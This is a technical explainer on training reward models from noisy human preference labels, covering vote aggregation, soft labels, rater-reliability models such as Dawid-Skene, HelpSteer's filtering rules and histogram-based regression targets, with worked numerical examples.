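# Learning from noisy preference labels: label smoothing, loss correction and underfitting

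## How human preferences become noisy training labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers tune language models on human judgements. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or score answers one at a time. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and its predictions replace human judgements while the language model trains. The judgements are noisy because people misclick, waver and disagree, and a model fitted to them inherits some of that noise. Researchers developed many of the methods for handling noisy labels on image classification, where each image is assumed to have a correct label, but a comparison between two answers may not have one.

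One prompt in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to illustrate disagreement over length. A rater could reasonably choose either response. Four people judge each pair in MultiPref. Suppose that three of them choose the short response here and one chooses the long one.

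### From votes to a loss

A *preference label* records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. A *rating* is a score for a single response, for example on a scale of 1 to 5. Subtracting one response's rating from the other's can turn ratings into a preference label. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, three to five people score each response for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treat a gap of one point between two responses as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

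The three-to-one vote on the necklaces can enter a training set in several forms. Majority voting, which is common practice, turns it into one record, "short beats long", and discards the dissenting vote. Keeping every vote gives four records, one of which contradicts the other three. The vote can also become a single record labeled 0.75, the fraction of votes for "short". A label of 0 or 1 is called a *hard label*, and a probability between them is called a *soft label*.

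These records train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score that later training tries to raise. The link between scores and choices is usually the *Bradley-Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The *margin*, m, is the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the loser. Training minimises the standard cross-entropy loss, −log σ(m), which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also starts from.

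Suppose the reward model gives the short answer 3 and the long one 1. The margin is 2, so the model puts the chance of choosing the short answer at σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and the loss on the majority's label is about 0.13. If the record carries the dissenter's label instead, the margin is −2 and the loss is about 2.13. The size of the model's update depends on the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. That is 0.12 for the majority's label and 0.88 for the dissenter's, so a label that contradicts a confident model pulls on it about seven times as hard as one that agrees, even if the contradicting label is a mistake. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points to the same property in direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies this loss to the language model itself without a separate reward model.

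With all four votes in the data, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability is 0.75, which corresponds to a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. If the data contain only the majority's hard label, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows.

### Slips, close calls and differences of taste

Raters can depart from one another, or from their own earlier answers, for quite different reasons.

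*Slips* are the simplest kind of label noise. Wang and colleagues print a pair in which a user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other supplies an address. A rater who meant to reward the refusal but clicked the wrong button has made a slip, and would call it a mistake. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, also include misread instructions, sloppiness and faulty interfaces, and *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) adds momentary inattention and fatigue. Better instructions and software reduce slips.

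*Close calls* are comparisons in which the choice is nearly random, so even a careful rater might choose one response today and the other next week. In another of the printed pairs, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. The average margin between the two responses across ten reward models was 0.0027.

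There is some direct evidence that raters contradict their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat a total of 75 of their earlier comparisons after three days, with their previous answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. This difference is in the expected direction, but with only 46 and 29 repeats in the two groups, it could be due to chance. It may be more surprising that about a quarter of the strong preferences did not recur.

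*Differences of taste or values* persist when the same people compare the same responses again, because someone who likes short answers will still like them. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples they examined by hand, verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format, aesthetic taste and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error.

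The study shows that taste is a large source of strong disagreement in these datasets, but it does not show how common slips are. It excluded pairs on which every rater had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference, which removed many close calls from the count. Its "errors" category covers faults in the responses, such as invented facts that some raters catch and others miss, and does not include misclicks.

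Only slips are clearly errors, because only in those cases is there a definite right answer that the rater failed to record. In a close call, the minority labels carry information. If 55 people in 100 prefer A, the model learns from the 45 votes for B that the margin is small. A cleaning procedure that reversed all 45 would teach it a confident preference that nobody holds. When raters differ in taste, the "true label" is undefined until someone specifies whose preference the model should learn.

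### Where the noise falls

The *noise rate*, written ε, is the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. It depends heavily on what counts as true. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) defines the truth as whichever response a reference reward model scores higher. Its simulated "stochastic" rater chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and every choice of the lower-scoring response counts as noise. Under that convention, a pair with choice probabilities of 55% and 45% has a noise rate of 45%. If the truth is instead the Bradley-Terry probability itself, the same votes have a noise rate of zero, so noise rates from works that use different conventions are not comparable.

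*Symmetric noise* flips every label with the same probability ε, regardless of the example or the answer. Liang and colleagues show that a model that fits the noisy data perfectly learns the probability P + (1 − 2P)ε, where P is the clean probability. The learned probability is always closer to one half. In the necklace example, 20% random flips lower the short answer's probability from 0.88 to about 0.73 and its margin from 2 to about 1. The model still ranks the short answer higher, as it would for any ε below one half.

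*Class-dependent noise* has a separate error rate for each true label. It matters most when people mark single responses good or bad, since they may mark a poor response good more often than they mark a good one bad. For pairs, Liang and colleagues note that both labels have the same error rate, because the order of the responses is arbitrary and swapping them swaps the label. This holds as long as position does not affect the judgment, but it can with AI judges. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that three language models reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items when the two responses were swapped.

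*Instance-dependent noise* varies from one example to the next. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) contrasts two cases. In the first, a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and a response moves it to 2 PM, which hardly any rater would reward. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and raters could prefer either. A single error rate ε for both pairs would be too high for the first and too low for the second. Instance-dependent noise is the most realistic description of preference data, but it is the hardest to use because a separate error rate for each pair can't be estimated from one label per pair.

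### How often raters agree

Most later work cites agreement figures from a few early projects. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers who had designed the task agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, as would be expected if the noise were instance-dependent. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labelers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)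 reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowd workers, whom the company had not filtered for agreement.

Some of the disagreement in preference labels comes from the question annotators are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement when crowd workers gave one overall verdict, but 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately.

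A 63% agreement rate between researchers and crowd workers is consistent with several error rates. If the researchers are always right, the crowd workers err 37% of the time. If both groups err independently at the same rate ε, agreement equals (1 − ε)² + ε², so ε is about 24%. If every comparison is a close call on which three-quarters of people favor the same option, agreement is also about 63%, even though nobody has made a mistake.

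The same caution applies to the widely repeated claim that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. It goes back to a table in which Gao and colleagues collected rates of disagreement with some reference judgement, such as 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench. These rates depend on which reference is used. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref items on which two experts agreed with each other and two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and crowd workers still gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, where ties are allowed, the two experts disagreed on half the items, so an answer key based on one expert's labels would often differ from one based on the other's.

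Newer estimates of label noise use software instead of a second human. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) ran five datasets through Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
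| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The last row's figure for SHP, which would make its labels barely better than coin tosses, is probably inflated because this work scores responses one at a time, while HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons. A good response that lost to a better one looks mislabelled when it is scored alone. The low figures are no more reliable as error rates, because a classifier can learn a mistake that raters make consistently and then fail to flag it.

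Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the margin between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models tended to score the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. On a separate validation set, GPT-4's judgments matched the recorded label for only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, against 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. This is decent evidence that many of the lowest-margin labels are wrong, though GPT-4 and the reward models may both favor qualities that the original raters did not. The figures of 25%, 37% and 39% could each be called the noise rate of this dataset, but they measure different things.

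### Two ways to fail

Noise harms a model through both variance and bias. *Variance* is the part of a model's error that changes with the particular sample of labels, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. *Bias* is the part that remains however many labels are collected. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this distinction to raters. Independent effects centred on a stable preference average out, but a persistent shift does not, such as raters under shared strain all coming to favour soothing answers. The paper hypothesises such a shift and does not measure it, but the arithmetic holds for any shared leaning. Random flips add to both kinds of error because they make small samples less reliable and shrink the margins in a way that more data from the same raters will not repair.

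*Overfitting* means learning quirks of the training labels, including their errors, which makes the model perform worse on new data. *Underfitting* means failing to learn structure that the data contain, which results in poor accuracy on clean labels in both training and test data. If 20% of the training labels are flipped at random, a model that predicts every true preference correctly will match only about 80% of them. Accuracy of 80% on these noisy labels is therefore not a sign of underfitting, and a model that reaches 100% has memorised the errors.

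A model fitted to every label as given may learn the labeling errors along with the preferences, but a model trained to discount the labels too heavily may fail to learn the preferences. Label smoothing replaces the target (1, 0) with (1 − α, α). At α = 0, each error counts in full. At α = ½, the loss is lowest when every margin is zero, so the model learns no preferences.

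## Combining several people's ratings before training

When several people judge the same item, a developer can reduce label noise by combining their ratings before training. The simplest methods treat all raters as equally good and each item as having one right answer. More elaborate methods estimate how lenient or accurate each rater is, which requires more data and further assumptions.

### Majority votes and mean scores

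Majority voting works well against raters' occasional mistakes. If each rater errs independently 24% of the time, one of the rates that would explain Anthropic's 63% agreement figure, the majority of three raters is wrong 14.5% of the time and the majority of five 9.3%. Voting doesn't help when all five raters believe the same invented fact.

Majority voting exaggerates the preference in close calls. Suppose that 75% of people prefer A to B in a large group of similar pairs. The majority of three raters will favor A in 84% of those pairs, and the majority of five in 90%. A model that fits these labels learns a margin of about 1.7 with three raters or 2.2 with five, while the true preferences correspond to 1.1. Adding raters makes the distortion worse, although the model still ranks A above B.

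A *mean score* averages the ratings instead. It assumes that the steps between grades are equally large and that all raters use the scale the same way. If independent ratings of an item have variance σ² around its true mean, the average of n ratings has variance σ²/n, so using four raters instead of one halves the standard error.

Averaging also keeps the strength of a preference, which a vote discards. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked raters to compare two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), excluding zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether these strengths are informative by withholding one rater's judgment and predicting its direction from the others. Stronger judgments predicted the direction better, and in the middle and top strength groups the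 withheld rater always agreed. But the test covered only pairs on which all the remaining raters agreed, and the dataset's own filter removes outlying judgments, which probably contributed to this perfect agreement.

Averaging ratings can hide disagreement, because a mean of 3 out of 5 may come from raters who all gave a 3 or from raters split evenly between 1 and 5.

### Vote fractions as soft labels

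For yes-or-no judgments and pairs, a developer can train on the fraction of votes directly. If a fraction p of raters preferred A, and d is A's score minus B's, the loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

This loss is the average of the ordinary loss over the individual votes, so it is lowest when the model's probability equals the vote fraction, as in the necklace example. The raters must be a fair sample of the people whose preferences matter, but the pair doesn't need to have a right answer.

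*Training a classifier with a probabilistic data set* (Carpenter, 2023) compares three ways of training on uncertain labels in a simulation. Each of 32 runs drew 32 new true coefficients and generated 1,024 training items with correlated features. Because Carpenter had set up the simulation, the exact probability of a positive label was known for every item. Carpenter then trained a logistic regression on each item's most probable class, on one class sampled according to its probability, or on both classes weighted by their probabilities. Carpenter fitted each version by Bayesian estimation and by penalized maximum likelihood.

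| Label for each item | Squared error in coefficients, Bayesian | Squared error in coefficients, maximum likelihood | Log probability per test item, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 15.1 | 11.9 | −0.30 |
| One sampled class | 4.9 | 5.0 | −0.26 |
| Both classes, weighted | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.25 |

Lower errors are better, as are log probabilities closer to zero. Sampled labels have the right proportions on average but add randomness, which weighting removes. Taking the most probable class also removes the randomness but introduces bias, because an item with a 55% chance of being positive gets the same label as one with a 99% chance.

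Carpenter concludes that nobody should use majority voting for crowdsourced labels, but the simulation results don't support this for every purpose. The worst method's coefficient errors were roughly five to seven times the best method's, but the predictions differed much less, and the simulation did not measure how often each model picked the right class. The simulation also supplied exact probabilities to a model of the correct form, whereas five raters can supply only a rough estimate of the probability. When all five agree, the estimate is 1, which is usually too extreme.

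### Three votes out of five and thirty out of fifty

*Shrinkage* addresses this by pulling each item's mean toward the overall mean, and pulling harder when the item has few ratings:

estimate = (n·x̄ + k·μ) / (n + k).

Here x̄ is the mean of the item's n ratings, μ is the mean over all items, and k controls how strongly the estimate is pulled toward μ. The formula is equivalent to adding k imaginary ratings equal to μ. The best k is the variance of ratings within an item divided by the variance of the true means between items, so k should be larger when raters are noisy and smaller when items really differ.

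If pairs are in random order, μ = 0.5. With k = 10, three votes for A out of five give an estimate of (3 + 5)/(5 + 10) = 0.53, and thirty out of fifty give (30 + 5)/(50 + 10) = 0.58. Both panels voted 60% for A, but the larger panel's estimate stays closer to 60% because fifty votes are better evidence that people prefer A.

With five votes, the formula multiplies the item's own mean by 5/15, or one third, which cuts the variance to a ninth. If the true share of people who prefer A is 60%, the expected squared error falls from 0.048 to about 0.010. But if the true share is 90%, the estimate averages only 0.63, and the expected squared error rises from 0.018 to 0.073. Over all pairs, if k = 10 is the right value, the average error falls from 0.045 to 0.015, although it rises for items that are unusually good or bad.

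In this example, an item with five votes cannot score above 0.67, even if the vote is unanimous, while an item with fifty can reach 0.92. Sorting by the shrunken mean therefore favors items that many people have rated, which is a problem for someone building a quality classifier to find exceptional texts. If all items have the same number of votes, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, and for pairs it amounts to the label smoothing discussed in a later section.

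### Removing leniency and scale

Raters who agree about quality may still use the scale differently. A simple model writes rater j's score for item i as

score = b_j + a_j·θ_i + error,

where θ_i is the item's quality, b_j is the rater's leniency and a_j is how widely the rater spreads scores. The usual shortcut is to subtract each rater's mean and divide by that rater's standard deviation. Suppose one rater averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4 from the lenient rater becomes −0.4, slightly below average, and the same score from the strict rater becomes +1.

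Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, give an unusually clear example of leniency. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of each dialect label every comment in it as sexist or not. All nine raters scored between 95.3% and 100% on hidden test comments with clear answers, but the share of comments labeled sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3% among the Moroccan raters. These raters probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, since they all judged the same comments and inattention is unlikely to explain the gap.

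Standardizing each group's scores goes wrong when the groups rate different material. In HelpSteer3, one company's raters handled general, science and coding prompts and mostly chose "better" in one direction or the other. Another company's raters handled the multilingual prompts and gave more hedged judgments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses. Standardizing would remove any real difference between the prompts along with differences in how the raters use the scale. Some raters from each group need to judge the same items to separate these effects.

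Comparisons avoid part of the problem. When one rater scores both responses, the rater's leniency b_j appears in both scores and cancels in the difference, but the spread a_j does not.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Leniency corrections still give a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard alternative in 1979, and *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) describes it for yes-or-no labels. Suppose raters mark single responses as acceptable (1) or not (0). The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each response has an unobserved true category, and that a share π of responses is truly acceptable. Rater j marks an acceptable response correctly with probability s_j, the *sensitivity*, and an unacceptable one correctly with probability t_j, the *specificity*. The model also assumes that raters err independently given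 the true category.

If developers knew the true categories, they could count each rater's errors, and if they knew the error rates, they could work out the probable categories. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with p_i, the probability that item i is acceptable, equal to its fraction of "acceptable" votes.
2. Estimate the raters from the items. Set π to the average p_i. Set s_j to Σ p_i·y_ij / Σ p_i and t_j to Σ (1 − p_i)(1 − y_ij) / Σ (1 − p_i), where y_ij is rater j's label for item i and the sums run over the items that j rated.
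3. Estimate the items from the raters. Let A_i be π times the probability of the observed labels if the item is acceptable, which multiplies s_j for every rater who marked it 1 and 1 − s_j for every rater who marked it 0. Let B_i be 1 − π times the corresponding product for an unacceptable item, with t_j for every 0 and 1 − t_j for every 1. Then p_i = A_i / (A_i + B_i).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

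Suppose that half of all responses are acceptable. One rater, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, rejects a response, and two raters with 0.6 for both accept it. The probability that a response is acceptable and gets these ratings is A = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that it is unacceptable and gets them is B = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. Given these ratings, the response therefore has a probability of A / (A + B) = 0.2 of being acceptable, so the majority is probably wrong. Training can use 0.2 as a soft label, which Han and colleagues consider the best use of such a model.

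When the two responses in each pair are shown in random order, a rater's sensitivity and specificity are equal, so a single accuracy per rater is enough. Each vote then adds log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) to the log odds of the response it favors. This is 2.2 for a rater with 90% accuracy and 0.41 for one with 60%, so one vote from a 90% rater outweighs five from 60% raters.

The model fits the data equally well if every category is reversed and every rater is worse than chance, so Han and colleagues restrict it to raters who do better than chance. They also add a difficulty for each item, because the original model treats mistakes on hard and easy items alike. Neither change helps if raters share a misconception, since the model assumes their errors are independent.

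Differences of taste cause a more serious problem. If most raters like short answers and one consistently prefers long ones, the model will estimate that this person is inaccurate and reduce the weight of all their votes, including those on questions of fact. *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings* (Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) partly addresses this by letting the expected spread of opinion depend on the features of each item. A rater who departs from the mean then loses less credibility where opinions naturally vary. The model, which was applied to 24,132 ratings of smartphone videos, allows this spread to remain even with many ratings, whereas most earlier models treat all uncertainty about an item as a shortage of data.

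*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) adds rater reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Rater r follows the model with probability q_r and otherwise picks at random, so the chance that r prefers A is q_r·σ(d) + (1 − q_r)/2. The algorithm also alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability that each vote was a real judgment, then uses those probabilities as weights to update the scores and each q_r. If q_r is 0.8 and the model gives A an 88% chance of winning, a vote for A gets a weight of 0.88 and a vote for B gets 0.49. A prior shrinks q_r toward a typical value for raters with few votes.

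They resampled several datasets and checked how often each method found the same best item as it did on the full data. With screened raters in an image comparison study, an ordinary Bayesian Bradley-Terry model did so 98.9% of the time and theirs 99.8%. With unscreened raters, the rates were 24.3% and 61.9%. The correlation between full rankings barely changed, from 0.851 to 0.856. So the method helps mainly when bad raters are present and only the top item matters. It also needs many comparisons per rater and per item, so it suits a leaderboard, where the same few systems are compared repeatedly, better than a preference dataset in which three people rate each pair once.

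### How HelpSteer2 filtered and averaged its ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, used a much simpler procedure. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed the roughly 10% of samples in which even those differed by more than two points. Together with quality checks by the company that supplied the raters, these steps excluded about half of all annotations from the final 10,681 pairs.

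Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, applied a similar rule to direct comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3. They averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair and rounded to the nearest whole number. They dropped pairs whose closest three judgments were too far apart, such as a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three span four points. Judgments of −1, −1 and 1 average about −0.3, which rounds to 0, and the team excluded such pairs from training as too uncertain. These near-ties made up 22% of the pairs left after the first filter, and removing them left 7,118 pairs. HelpSteer3 follows the same rule for 40,476 pairs and publishes the near-ties, but also excludes them from training.

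Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 for the raw comparisons to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 without the near-ties. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large gaps more than small ones. Removing the judgments that disagree raises agreement whether or not they were mistakes, so the increase is not good evidence that the labels became more accurate. The filter can't reject any pair with five raters, because at least three of their scores must fall on the same side of zero, and three scores on the same side differ by at most two points. If five people give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2, the rule keeps the first three and records −2, "the first response is better". The record doesn't show that two people held the opposite view just as strongly.

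Training results are better evidence. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same base model scored 79.1% with Open Assistant data, 73.9% with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had only one rater per response. These datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions to raters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering. It does show that a small, heavily filtered dataset can outperform much larger ones.

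### Should disagreement survive?

The best argument for averaging out disagreement starts from results like these. Some disagreement is carelessness, a developer usually needs one score per response, and near-ties give a reward model little information about which response to favor. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang, Dong and colleagues write that differences can reflect subjectivity rather than misunderstanding. They chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise.

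The opposing view is that a split vote is often the correct answer. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the right target, not a noisy measurement of something else. They trained small classifiers on fixed text or image features, using either the majority label or the full distribution as the target, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

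| Dataset | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, full distribution | Distance from raters' distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

The last column gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the raters' votes exactly. It fell by 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of about 20%, although the paper's abstract gives the average as 32%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because training on the full distribution minimizes this divergence. Accuracy improved clearly only on ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 raters per item.

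Bazaid and Zubiaga found less benefit with three raters per comment. They fine-tuned two Arabic language models on majority labels and on vote fractions. Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, averaged 0.751 across the three dialects with both kinds of label. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes was about 25 percentage points with majority labels and 24 with vote fractions. Training on vote fractions generally brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones, as one would expect if the models had simply become less confident about everything. The models were also poor at predicting which comments people would dispute. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, they ranked the contested one as more uncertain 60% to 66% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for a baseline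 that used only word frequencies.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found little change in accuracy and better-matched probabilities with few raters per item. The number of raters probably matters, because three votes can produce only four fractions and one mistaken vote moves the label by a third. But some studies with small panels have found larger benefits. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had at least three people label each of 1,482 tweets for arguments with unstated parts. In preliminary experiments, soft labels worked better than majority votes, especially on the tweets that raters disagreed about most. Pastor and Oostdijk also distinguish inconsistent labels caused by the difficulty of the task from real differences in interpretation, and only the differences in interpretation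 are worth preserving for their own sake.

None of those five datasets contains preferences between AI responses. Zhang and colleagues, who traced most disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to taste and ambiguous prompts, also tested how a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores handles such disagreement. On new pairs, the model predicted nearly as large a gap between responses when different raters had strongly preferred opposite ones (1.34 points on average) as when raters agreed on a winner (1.57 points). For pairs that raters agreed were tied, the average gap was 0.86 points.

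Training on every vote did not fix this. On MultiPref, it lowered a Bradley-Terry model's average confidence in its preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties, which narrowed the gap between them. The Arabic study showed a similar general loss of confidence. A single score per response also can't distinguish a pair that leaves everyone indifferent from one that splits people into two groups with strong opposing preferences, because both call for a margin of zero. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Its probability of ranking a divisive pair above an agreed one was 0.16 higher than that of standard models.

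Even accurate soft labels leave open what a language model should do when people disagree. If 60% of people prefer short answers, the reward model learns to score short answers slightly higher, and a language model trained to raise that score still moves toward giving everyone short answers. For this reason, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat labeling as a collective decision in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They argue that the people a system affects, who are rarely its raters, should have a say in which labels and sources it uses.

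## Turning graded ratings into training targets

Once a developer has settled on one grade for a response or text, they must convert it into a target for the training loss. A grade of 4 out of 5 can become a number, a class, a probability distribution, a yes-or-no label or one side of a comparison. The choice affects which information from the grade is kept and how a rater's mistake changes the training.

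### Six targets from one rating

Suppose raters grade a response one point too low 10% of the time and one point too high 10% of the time. The table shows the training target each method produces for a response that deserves a 4, and how that target changes if the rater mistakenly gives it a 3. The yes-or-no label has its cut-off at 4, and the pairwise comparison is against a response rated 3.

| Method | Target for a 4 | What it discards | Effect of a slip to 3 |
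|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | The number 4 | How far raters differ | Pulls the prediction down |
| One class of five | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | The order of the grades | Costs as much as a slip to 1 |
| Ordered class | A score between two learned cut points | The assumption of equal steps | Pulls the score toward the next interval |
| Histogram | Most probability on 4, some on 3 and 5 | Certainty about the exact grade | Moves the target, which still overlaps the correct one |
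| Cut-off at 4 | Yes | The difference between 4 and 5, and among 1, 2 and 3 | Reverses the label |
| Comparison | "Beats the other response" | How good either response is | Creates a tie |

A regression model trained with squared error learns the average rating of similar responses, so rating errors in opposite directions cancel out. They don't cancel at the top of the scale, where a response that deserves a 5 can only be rated too low, so its average might be 4.9. The gradient also grows with the size of the error, so if the model predicts 4, a mistaken rating of 1 has three times the effect of a rating of 3.

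Ordinal regression limits that pull. It gives each response a score s and learns four cut points, c₁ to c₄, that divide the scores into five grades:

P(grade ≤ k) = σ(c_k − s).

With cut points at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a response with a score of 2 has a 46% chance of being rated 4, a 27% chance of being rated 5 and a 22% chance of being rated 3. The slope of the loss at that score is 0.68 if the label is 3 and 0.99 if it is 1, and it never exceeds 1 at any score.

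When a cut-off converts grades into binary labels, a small rating error reverses the label if it crosses the cut-off and has no effect otherwise. With the cut-off at 4, 10% of the responses that deserve a 4 are mislabeled. With the cut-off at 3, none of those are, but 10% of the responses that deserve a 3 are. The label noise is therefore instance-dependent, even though raters make errors at the same rate for both grades.

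When two responses are compared by their ratings, either rating can be wrong. If the errors are independent, the better response gets the higher rating 83% of the time, the two tie 16% of the time, and the order reverses 1% of the time. In this case, developers who drop ties discard many more pairs than they mislabel.

### Spreading a score over bins

The histogram target comes from a loss that Imani and White introduced in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (2018). Its usual form, HL-Gauss, centers a bell curve on the rating and gives each grade the area of the curve that falls in its bin. For a rating y and a bell curve with standard deviation w, the probability of grade k is proportional to

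Φ((k + ½ − y)/w) − Φ((k − ½ − y)/w),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dividing by the total over all grades makes the probabilities sum to one. The model learns to match them by minimising cross-entropy, and its final prediction is the average grade under its own histogram.

The width w is a free choice. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, mostly use 0.75 of a bin for reinforcement learning. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, recommend two bins' width on a scale with 100 bins. On a five-grade scale, the two widths give these targets:

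| Rating | Width | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.235 | 0.507 | 0.235 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.089 | 0.165 | 0.238 | 0.269 | 0.238 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.307 | 0.662 | 4.63 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.112 | 0.206 | 0.298 | 0.337 | 3.76 |

The means fall because the scale cuts off the upper part of the curve. At a width of 2, the gap between the means for ratings of 4 and 5 shrinks from 1 to 0.36. Even at a width of 0.75, truncation can change how responses rank. Ratings split evenly between 3 and 5 average 4, but their targets average 3.82, below the 3.95 for a response that everyone rates 4.

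Truncation causes all of this bias, because a complete bell curve has its mean at the rating. The remedy is to pad the histogram with bins for grades that nobody can give. Imani and colleagues recommend padding each end by three times the curve's width. At a width of 0.75, two extra bins on each side bring the mean for a rating of 5 back to almost exactly 5. Even with padding, the best histogram is the raters' distribution smoothed by the bell curve, so its spread overstates how much they disagree.

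Rounding causes a separate bias when the rating is an average such as 3.6. Putting all the probability on grade 4 overstates the score by 0.4, while splitting it 40% to grade 3 and 60% to grade 4 keeps the mean at 3.6. Imani and colleagues compared these targets with HL-Gauss and ordinary squared error on locating CT images within the body. The average test error was 0.335 with all the probability in a single bin, 0.103 with the split, 0.098 with HL-Gauss and 0.176 with squared error. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage over a single bin therefore came from avoiding rounding error, which whole-number grades don't have.

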